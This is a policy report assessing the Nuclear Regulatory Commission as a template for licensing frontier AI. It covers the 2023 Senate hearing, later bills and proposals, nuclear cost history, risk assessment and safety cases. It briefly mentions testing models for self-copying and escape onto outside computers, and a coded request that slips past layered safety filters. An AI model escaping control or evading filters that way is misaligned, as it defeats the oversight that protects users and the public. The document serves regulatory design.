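# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model for regulating frontier AI

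## What the NRC is and who has proposed an AI version

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses, inspects and writes safety rules for civilian nuclear facilities. Since 2023, senators, scholars and company executives have proposed a similar agency for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the appeal is the rule that nobody in the United States may build or run a power reactor until the NRC has approved it.

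### The agency and its origin

The NRC oversees 94 power reactors and 31 research and test reactors, along with fuel plants, radioactive materials in medicine and industry, and nuclear waste. Five commissioners lead it. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. The president also picks the chairman, who acts as spokesman and chief executive. The other commissioners choose the staff's senior managers and set the policies it works under, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger 2026), but they do not manage the staff from day to day. The law requires no particular qualification, though 74% of the 42 people who have served as commissioners held a technical degree.

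The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had the conflicting jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power. Critics came to see it as too friendly to the industry, and Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act gave licensing and safety to the new NRC, which opened in January 1975, and research and promotion to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Although the NRC was legally a new agency, four of its first five commissioners had worked with the AEC.

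The split gave the NRC a single goal, safety. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC's Problem Isn't Caution. It's Architecture* attributes the agency's present troubles to that design, because the country now wants other things from nuclear power as well. The split also left politicians with some power over the NRC. The Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* describes "layers of independence and oversight", and in 2025 a president fired a sitting commissioner for the first time.

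### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On May 16, 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony on AI from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), differs slightly from the common account that Altman proposed an NRC for AI.

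In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability, but he named no agency as a model. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, brought up the NRC. Graham said that you can't simply build a nuclear power plant, because a commission governs how you build it and issues the license, and he asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the agency issuing the license should be able to take it away.

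Later, Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont who had already introduced a bill for a digital commission, compared an AI system to a reactor that needs a license before anyone builds it. "I think it's a great analogy," Altman replied. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, presented this as praise of the NRC itself, though Welch had not mentioned the NRC in that exchange. Altman endorsed requiring permission in advance, but not the NRC's process for granting it.

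Altman gave his fullest description when John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would hold models to safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Jon Ossoff of Georgia then asked where the licensing line should fall. Altman answered that the amount of computing used to train a model would be the easiest measure, but a capability threshold would be more accurate. Pressed for examples, he named a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and a model that could help create new biological agents. He also told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the license was for systems that would come on the way to artificial general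 intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023.

Marcus based at least part of his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. A developer would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside scientists would review it and assess whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Marcus also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. The FDA and the NRC both require approval in advance, but the FDA approves medicines sold to millions of people, while the NRC approves plants on single sites. A widely used AI model looks more like a medicine in this respect, although nobody at the hearing pursued the point.

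Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely on existing regulators. She was open to some licensing ("some of them, potentially, yes"), and when Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine a future need for a specialized agency, she said she could.

Several people at the hearing doubted that an agency would work. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow, since they can take a decade or more, but he shared the worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates or another special interest. He was specifically concerned about rules so burdensome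 that only big companies can comply, which keep out small rivals and accomplish little else. Altman wanted regulation to focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and to leave room for startups and open-source developers.

Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, raised the more practical objection that Congress could create ten agencies, but the companies "will run circles around them" if the agencies lack money and scientific expertise. This seems the hardest of the objections to answer with a statute alone, because although a legislature can exempt small firms by law, passing a law does not give an agency scientists who understand the newest models.

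The senators and witnesses used the NRC mainly as shorthand. None of them discussed how it reviews an application, how long that takes or how it decides that a reactor is safe enough. The hearing is therefore good evidence that licensing had support from both parties and a leading AI company in 2023, but it gives little reason to think anyone had worked out how a nuclear-style regulator for AI would operate.

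The company's position had changed by May 2025. Fortune (2025) recalled the licensing proposal when Altman returned to the Senate that month for a hearing mostly about winning a technological race with other countries. Tech Policy Press reported that he and three other executives now urged a hands-off approach, which it called a notable shift.

### Later proposals

*When Code Isn't Law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2024) makes an academic version of the argument, starting from a difficulty that the senators had mostly passed over. Regulators of older technologies could check a design against a rule, but they cannot do this with deep learning systems, because the behavior of these systems emerges from training and no engineer specifies it in advance. The article still favors an expert agency, arguing that the model has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. It proposes an adapted version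 with consolidated authority, licensing, mandatory disclosure of training data and modeling, and the power to intervene quickly. It also calls for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. Governments would support research into designs that developers can prove safe while the agency contains the risks of today's opaque models.

If nobody can audit current models against a regulation, a licensing agency would have to decide on applications it cannot fully assess, at least until the research succeeds. That could be a reason to refuse most licenses or to postpone licensing. Judge and colleagues instead treat it as a reason to build the agency and the science together. Their position is defensible, but it makes the agency's early years quite unlike the nuclear case they start from.

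The idea returned to politics in 2026. In June Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an independent AI agency like the nuclear commission. In September the legal scholar Cass Sunstein went into more detail. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, sets out sixteen short notes on a new agency and describes them as preliminary, incomplete and tentative. The powers that he says it should have are these:

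- to investigate and find facts;
- to require periodic disclosures and reports from AI companies;
- to make rules under ordinary administrative law, with review by the courts;
- to impose civil penalties, also with review by the courts;
- to issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats;
- to coordinate with similar bodies in other countries and gather information from them.

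Sunstein is more hesitant in other notes. The commission might have to publish a report on AI risks within 90 days of its creation, perhaps with a classified version, and might have to weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules. It might also have licensing authority, but he adds only "This is not clear." He says the same about the idea that AI companies should pay for the agency.

The NRC does both of the things Sunstein leaves open. It issues licenses, and it recovers about 90% of its budget in fees. He is more confident about borrowing the NRC's structure. He compares it with the Environmental Protection Agency, which has a single head and sits within the executive branch, and prefers five members and a chair because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. In principle he would also make the commission independent of the president, but he thinks recent Supreme Court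 rulings probably prevent Congress from doing so. A president could instead promise publicly not to remove members without cause, though no court could enforce that promise.

An agency with the firm powers Sunstein lists and no licensing could still demand information, fine a company and, in an emergency, order it to stop. But a developer could release a model without asking first, and the agency would have to notice any problem and act. Graham and Altman had agreed in 2023 that a developer should need a license before release. People who favor an "NRC for AI" can therefore disagree about whether it should include licensing, its central feature.

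### Three meanings of the nuclear comparison

A call to regulate AI like nuclear technology can mean creating a domestic safety regulator, an international inspectorate, or an arms control agreement. The NRC is a domestic safety regulator, which decides whether companies in its own country may build and run something hazardous. The model for an international inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons and publishes safety standards. In arms control, rival governments negotiate limits on their own weapons.

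People often switch between these nuclear comparisons. At the 2023 hearing, Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, Graham moved from the bomb to the power plant within a few sentences, and Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent for global rules. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists discusses Altman's NRC idea alongside a proposal from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, for an AI equivalent of the IAEA. It argues that the technologies' differences matter more than their similarities, because AI development, unlike that of nuclear weapons, is spread across tens of firms and countries. That is a serious problem for a treaty but much less of one for a domestic regulator, which has authority only over companies in its jurisdiction. Supervising tens of firms would not be unusual for a national agency, and Altman told the senators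 that few companies could afford to train the most advanced models.

The scholarly literature divides along similar lines. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz searched academic databases and the web, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. Hatz sorts the works into four groups: the early development and governance of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

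Some groups are much more optimistic than others. Studies about the 1940s focus on failures, especially the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, such as software being harder to monitor than physical material. Work on domestic safety regulation is the most hopeful, and Hatz calls it "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. Writers in this group want developers to show that risks stay below thresholds set in advance, and several want a single outside body with a clear mandate. Others discuss nuclear liability law, which places liability on the operator and caps it, or the reporting systems that plants and airlines use to learn from accidents and near misses.

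This optimism should be discounted somewhat, because it comes from about seven works, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and several draw on aviation, medicines or finance as much as on nuclear power. Hatz also left out works that made no explicit recommendation for AI governance or for reducing AI risk, which would probably have excluded a writer who examined the NRC and concluded only that it has nothing to teach.

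Critics of the analogy say that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing a rivalry precisely, including how AI differs from the nuclear case. It also lends credibility to ambitious proposals, because serious people once made equally ambitious ones. Finding out why a policy that worked for reactors would fail for AI is also useful.

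This is a good defense of studying the NRC but not much of a defense of copying it, and it does not answer critics who fear that the analogy would hold. Reason argues that the NRC has regulated nuclear power "to near death", which led to more pollution and more deaths than a larger nuclear industry would have caused, and it expects a similar AI agency to withhold benefits in the same way. Answering this objection requires evidence from the record of nuclear licensing.

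## Licensing: approval before a reactor runs or a model is released

The NRC approves a reactor only after a series of reviews that can take years. Anyone who wants the same for AI has to decide which reviews to copy and answer the charge that the reviews stopped Americans from building reactors.

### How a reactor gets its license

A company can choose between two routes to license a reactor. In the older one, it applies for a construction permit, builds most of the plant, and then applies for an operating license. Every commercial reactor running in the United States before 2023 was licensed this way. The company risked facing new demands in the second review after it had spent most of the money. In 1989 the NRC therefore added a combined license, which covers both construction and operation. A company can also get a site approved in advance, and a manufacturer can get a standard design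 certified so that later applicants do not have to defend the design again.

The steps for a combined license are these:

1. The company submits a safety analysis of the plant and its site, an environmental report, and plans for security and emergencies. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review, which usually takes about two months.
2. Staff engineers go through the application chapter by chapter, send the company written questions, and publish a safety evaluation and an environmental review. The NRC bills for this work by the hour, generally at a little over $300 in recent years.
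3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, examines the application and sends the commissioners its opinion.
4. People whom the plant would affect can ask for a hearing and contest specific points before a panel of judges. The law has long required a hearing even if nobody objects.
5. The commissioners decide. If they grant the license, the company builds the plant, and before loading fuel it must show that the plant meets every acceptance test in the license.
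6. To change the terms of the license later, the company needs an amendment, which the NRC must also approve. It can make smaller changes to the plant on its own if they meet certain criteria, for example that they raise the frequency of accidents no more than minimally.

Vogtle units 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first reactors to get a combined license. Southern Nuclear applied for a site permit in August 2006 and for the combined license in March 2008. The commissioners approved the license four to one in February 2012. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would adopt the safety lessons of the Fukushima accident. The license review took just under four years, and construction took almost three times as long. Unit 3 had to pass 398 acceptance tests before the NRC cleared it to load fuel in August 2022. It entered commercial service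 in July 2023, and Unit 4 followed in April 2024. The builders needed more than a hundred license amendments, and the cost rose from an estimated $14 billion to more than $30 billion.

NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, applied at the end of 2016 to have a design certified. The application ran to about 12,000 pages, and the company made more than two million further pages available for NRC staff to audit. NuScale said that preparing it all cost more than $500 million. The staff finished their technical review in August 2020, but the certification took legal effect only in February 2023. It covered only the design, so a customer would still have needed a license for a particular site.

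### What an AI license would cover

A reactor license applies to one machine in one place. It is less clear what an AI license should apply to. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the work into assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and points out that a government could license any of the three. Microsoft might need a license for a data center, and OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to release it. A government could instead grant a single license before development starts and require the developer to meet conditions throughout to keep it. Or it could require a license only for release, and refuse to grant it if the developer had trained the model carelessly.

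Smith warns against regulating only deployment, because a rival country could steal a model from a badly secured data center before its developer applied to release it. A release license would also not cover a model that a company used only for its own research, which is a considerable gap if the danger comes from what the most advanced systems do inside the companies that build them.

As evidence, Smith would ask for verified security measures and tests for dangerous abilities, run at regular intervals during training, before release and afterwards. The developer would have to show that the model behaves safely and fix any problems found in testing. Smith thinks many models will probably still show new abilities or weaknesses after release, so a license could also require the developer to monitor users' prompts and the model's answers. A regulator might struggle to judge this evidence well,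 since Smith describes the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes introducing licensing gradually. The rules would cover developers whose training runs exceed a computing threshold, initially 10^26 operations. These developers would first have to notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would also have to submit a safety case for it, and eventually they might need approval before starting. The rules for release would tighten in similar steps. Companies would first share their own test results, then outside bodies would test the models, and finally a regulator could authorize the release or require more tests, more safeguards or further training. To enforce these rules, governments could deny advanced chips to any company that refused to take part.

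The last stage of Belfield's plan would require one approval before training and another before release, much like the NRC's older route. It would also recreate the problem that led the NRC to add the combined license, because a developer could spend billions on an approved training run and then fail to get permission to release the model.

The computing threshold is a weaker part of the plan. Belfield chose computing because regulators often learn what a model can do only after training, but acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms let developers train more capable models with less computing. Algorithms have improved quickly since then, so a fixed threshold would miss some capable models. A regulator could reasonably add the capability threshold that Altman called more accurate. It would use computing to decide which models need approval before training,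 and measured abilities to decide which need approval before release.

The MONITOR Act is the proposal in Congress closest to the NRC's rule. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a "full-on licensing regime" because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. It would rely on independent verification organizations for testing, whereas the NRC's own staff review reactor applications. Two rival bills, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government block dangerous models, though the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

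Any such law also has to specify when an updated model needs a new approval. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of Trahan's bill requires a published report on each new or "substantially modified" model. The NRC has a comparable rule for which plant changes need a license amendment. But plants change slowly, while a developer may revise a model many times a year. A plant's owner can also estimate how a new pump affects the frequency of accidents, whereas it is much less clear how a small amount of extra training affects a model's risk.

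### Approval without published criteria

The United States already had a rough form of release approval when Schiff introduced the bill. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary testing program and said it authorized no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights observed in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the same section nevertheless calls for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need.

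Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) recounts. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Meanwhile, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

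The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The center is a liberal think tank and a critic of the president, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary system of preapproval. CBS News reported in September that the administration had not published the testing framework it finalized in August. Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, writes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still could not tell in October which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

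An applicant for a reactor license can read the rules before applying, read the staff's reasoning after the decision, and challenge a refusal in court. The AI companies had no published standard to meet. The legal basis for the June letter is also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law "a strained fit", partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

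Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which could eventually include limits on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It asks Congress to create a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes adding free-speech protections to any licensing system, though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

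These events weaken the claim that government cannot act quickly enough to control a release. They are also a good argument for some of the NRC's slower habits, such as publishing rules and giving written reasons. The system was still changing in December 2026, when six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

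### Did licensing stop nuclear construction?

Critics of the NRC think it did. The magazine *Reason* made the argument in 2023, and Blake Scholl, the founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, made it again in 2026. Some facts support them. Utilities canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and Vogtle 3 was the first reactor to go from application to operation under the NRC. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after inflation. Much of the increase came from changes that regulators required during construction, which forced crews to redo finished work while the owner paid interest on an idle plant.

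But demand for new plants fell at the same time. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis, and afterwards it grew less than half as fast, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. Construction costs had also begun to climb before the NRC existed. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found a steep rise among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972. The NRC therefore did not start the rise, but regulation may still have contributed to it, because the Atomic Energy Commission was tightening its own rules in those years.

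Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as labor supervision, accounted for more than half of the cost rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. The effects of regulation and management overlap, since some of the extra supervision was there to satisfy regulators.

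The NRC has also licensed reactors that were never finished. It issued combined licenses for 14 reactors between 2012 and 2018, and only the two at Vogtle were completed. The owners of two at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and by 2025 nobody had started building the other ten. NuScale's first planned customer, a group of utilities based in Utah, dropped its project in 2023 after the estimated cost rose sharply. The companies already had licenses or, in NuScale's case, a certified design. They stopped because they decided that the plants cost too much or that they did not need the power, not because they were waiting for permission.

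This is only a partial defense of the NRC, because safety rules affect a plant's price as well as its license date. But the record supports a narrower criticism than Reason and Scholl make. Regulation made reactors considerably more expensive, especially when the rules changed during construction, but it was one cause among several. The lesson for AI is that changing the requirements halfway through may do more harm than a long review.

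President Trump's executive order of May 2025 dealt with both problems. It told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on life extensions for existing ones within a year, and to cap the hourly fees it could collect so that delay would cost the agency money. It also ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules, with proposals due in nine months and final versions by November 2026. Reviews got faster. In December 2025 the staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, which took about 18 months from accepting the application instead of the 27 originally planned. But the new rules ran late. The NRC's main licensing proposal, which is 553 pages long (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), came out around the start of July 2026, more than four months after the deadline. That left less than five months to collect comments and write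 a final version.

### How long an AI review could take

Even the new 18-month limit would be very long for AI, because a model would be well out of date by the time the regulator approved it. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If that rate held, the horizon would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. If the best models could handle an eight-hour task on the day a developer applied, the best models on the day of the decision would handle one of 256 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work.

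METR measures mostly software tasks, and a 32-fold longer time horizon does not mean 32 times the danger. The rate also might not hold under licensing. A rule that covered training runs would slow the doubling, which some supporters would count as a benefit. If the rule covered only releases, developers could keep improving their models in private while the public waited for old ones.

An AI review need not take 18 months. The staff reviewing a reactor must consider earthquakes, cooling water and the evacuation of nearby towns, for a plant that may run for 60 years. A model has no site, and its developer can withdraw it from its own servers within hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. At METR's rate, models' time horizons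 would grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 in that time. Amodei runs a company that the rule would bind, and he was describing a pause before internal use, not a full licensing review, but his figures are some indication of the delay a leading developer considers tolerable. The government's informal clearance of GPT-5.6 took 12 days, though nobody outside knows how much it examined.

Short review deadlines are risky if a developer can release a model when the agency runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, must evaluate each frontier model before release. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model unexamined. The institute concludes that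 the requirement would constrain developers only as far as the center's staff and tools allow. Understaffing at the NRC causes delay instead, because a reactor cannot be built until the agency decides. A fast review that also protects the public therefore needs a well-funded agency with people who can test a new model as soon as it arrives, and Smith notes that the federal government lacks such expertise.

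### General-purpose models and small developers

Reactors all do the same job, and the NRC can list the accidents each must withstand. A general-purpose model may write software in one place and give medical advice in another, so a regulator has no single use to approve. In 2023, this was part of IBM's reason for wanting rules on particular uses.

A regulator could, however, license models by checking them for a short list of dangers, such as those Altman named to the senators, without approving any uses. It would leave medical advice, for example, to the authorities that already regulate medicine. This answers the objection for dangers that someone has thought of and knows how to test for, but some harms appear only once millions of people use a model, so a license would also need conditions that continue after release.

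The other objection is that burdensome rules keep out small rivals, which worries both Marcus and Smith. Compliance costs are largely fixed. If an application cost $50 million to prepare, it would add 5% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run and 50% to that of a $100 million one. NuScale's bill suggests that such a figure is possible. Some critics suspect that the large AI firms support licensing because it would keep out smaller competitors.

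Belfield replies that a high threshold would apply only to the five to ten largest companies, for which compliance would be a small share of development costs. The July FRONTIER Act goes further and sets heavier duties for "large" and "very large" developers than for others. Exemptions like these protect a startup while it is small, but a challenger that crosses the threshold still faces the full cost at once. The government could reduce that cost by paying for the tests. Congress did something similar in 2024 when it lowered the NRC's hourly rate for companies seeking to license advanced reactors.

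Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and change the model, so the developer cannot monitor its use or recall it, however much it spends. If every license required monitoring after release, it would in effect ban open release above the threshold. A legislature may decide that the most dangerous models justify a ban, but it should impose that ban openly rather than as a side effect of a monitoring rule.

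### Certification instead of permission

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private organizations to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, but would lose that protection if they broke the standards or acted recklessly. The government would audit the private organizations and could revoke the license of any that ignored violations.

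Ball's design avoids several problems with NRC-style licensing. Nobody has to wait for a government decision, a startup can release a model without a certificate, and private bodies can pay for expertise more easily than an agency can. The bodies could also revise their standards without a years-long rulemaking. But they would compete for developers' business, and the easiest way to win it may be to set weaker standards. Ball relies on government audits to prevent this, so the government would still need people who could tell a good standard from a lax one.

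The more basic difference is that a developer could refuse to take part. Protection from lawsuits attracts a company that expects to be sued and has money to lose. It offers little to a company that thinks a lawsuit unlikely, or whose model could cause more damage than it could pay for, and those are the cases where people most want approval in advance. The July FRONTIER Act borrows part of Ball's idea. A federal official would license the private verifiers, but verification would be compulsory for very large developers.

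## Risk calculations and safety cases

Anyone who licenses or certifies a reactor or an AI model has to judge whether it is safe enough. Nuclear engineers support that judgment with probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the chains of failures that could lead to a serious accident and multiplies their probabilities to estimate how often one will happen. In some countries they also write a safety case. Researchers have proposed both methods for frontier AI, although AI developers have far less data to put into them.

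### From a power cut to a damaged core

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the method. Analysts start with the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often each happens.

Analysts draw an event tree for each initiating event, with a branch at each point where a safety system could work or fail. Each path through the tree is a possible sequence of events that ends in either a safe shutdown or a damaged core. The analysts estimate the probabilities at the branches using fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that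 path. The frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage add up to the core damage frequency, the estimated number of such accidents per reactor per year. A fuller assessment also estimates how much radioactive material would escape and how it would affect people and property, with more uncertainty at each stage.

The following example is illustrative and does not describe a real plant. Suppose that a reactor loses grid power 0.03 times a year. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start with probability 0.02, and the probability that nobody restores power in time is 0.1. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage from this cause is

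0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0000012, or 1.2 in a million per year.

But generators may fail together because of contaminated fuel, a faulty part that both contain, or a flood. Suppose that 5% of generator failures have a shared cause. Then both fail together with probability 0.001, and each fails on its own with probability 0.019. The chance of losing both is 0.001 + 0.019 × 0.019, or about 0.00136, and the frequency of core damage rises to about 4.1 in a million per year. Shared causes now account for nearly three-quarters of the risk. They also make a third generator much less useful, if the shared cause would disable that one too:

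| Core damage per million years | Two generators | Three generators |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1.2 | 0.024 |
| 5% of failures shared | 4.1 | 3.0 |

AI developers also stack safeguards. A company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users type, and screen what the model answers. Suppose each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 50. If the misses were independent, about eight requests in a million would get past all three. If 5% of the misses had a shared cause, about one in 1,000 would, which is more than a hundred times as many. For example, if the company built both filters from the model they protect, a request written in an obscure code might fool all three safeguards. Attackers also look for such flaws on purpose and can reuse them, whereas a flood disables backup generators only by chance. A developer that multiplies the failure rates of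 its safeguards therefore has to show that they fail for different reasons.

### The NRC's safety goals

In 1986, the NRC adopted two safety goals: nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives make these goals more definite. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

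The 1986 statement does not include the better-known benchmark of less than one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a trial version from 1983 had a similar limit on core melts, but the commissioners left it out of the final text. In June 1990 they called the one-in-10,000 figure a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging the agency's rules on preventing accidents. They also said the uncertainties were still too large to use such numbers as licensing requirements.

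If each of the 94 American power reactors only just met the benchmark of one in 10,000 a year, the country could expect a core damage accident about once every 106 years, with about a 31% chance of at least one in any 40-year period. There has been one such accident since the NRC opened, at Three Mile Island in 1979, which is too few to show whether the fleet does better or worse than the benchmark.

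The worldwide record looks worse. In its answers to common questions about risk assessment, the NRC cites a count of six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, about four times the benchmark rate. The agency objects that this count treats every plant as identical, although designs and sites differ and owners made improvements after each accident. That is a fair objection to using the world average for a particular American plant. But real accidents also have causes that analysts left out of their calculations, and analysts cannot include an accident path that nobody has thought of.

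In an older report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that plant owners' risk calculations ignored the used fuel stored in pools, and that the NRC required the calculations without setting minimum standards for them. Engineering societies have since published such standards. An AI regulator would face the same complaint if it asked for risk estimates before anyone had agreed how to make them.

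### What goes into a safety case

British nuclear regulation centers on the safety case, the operator's argument that its plant is safe, which the regulator judges largely against broad principles. The NRC relies more on detailed rules. An American applicant submits a safety analysis report, the core of its license application, to show how its plant meets those rules, and the NRC presumes that a compliant plant adequately protects the public. The difference is one of degree, since British operators also follow technical standards and American operators also calculate risks.

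*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the safety case to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to look for dangers the rules did not mention. With AI, there is also the problem that nobody yet knows which rules to write. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends starting with mostly high-level principles, supervising closely how developers meet them, and making the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. The paper assumes that regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. That assumption seems right for now, although assessing practices also takes expertise.

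Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch an example of each:

- **Scope:** the system and the conditions in which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model online, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff.
- **Objectives:** what "safe enough" means. The model must have a probability below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
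- **Arguments:** why the system meets the objectives. The sketch uses an "inability argument", which claims that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous abilities.
- **Evidence:** test results, consultations with experts, reports from outsiders who attacked the system, and a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release.

The sketch allows for a year of progress in prompting and in the tools that people attach to models. If the model's abilities grow beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case. A regulator could use such a limit to decide when an updated model needs new approval.

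A regulator using a safety case would start by assuming that the system is unsafe. It would look for gaps in the developer's argument, or have an independent reviewer do so, and ask the developer to fill them. It could then approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions, and inspectors could later check whether the claims still held.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient, and its evidence falls far short of its objective. Tests may show that a model cannot do certain things under certain conditions, but it is hard to see how they could show that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10 million.

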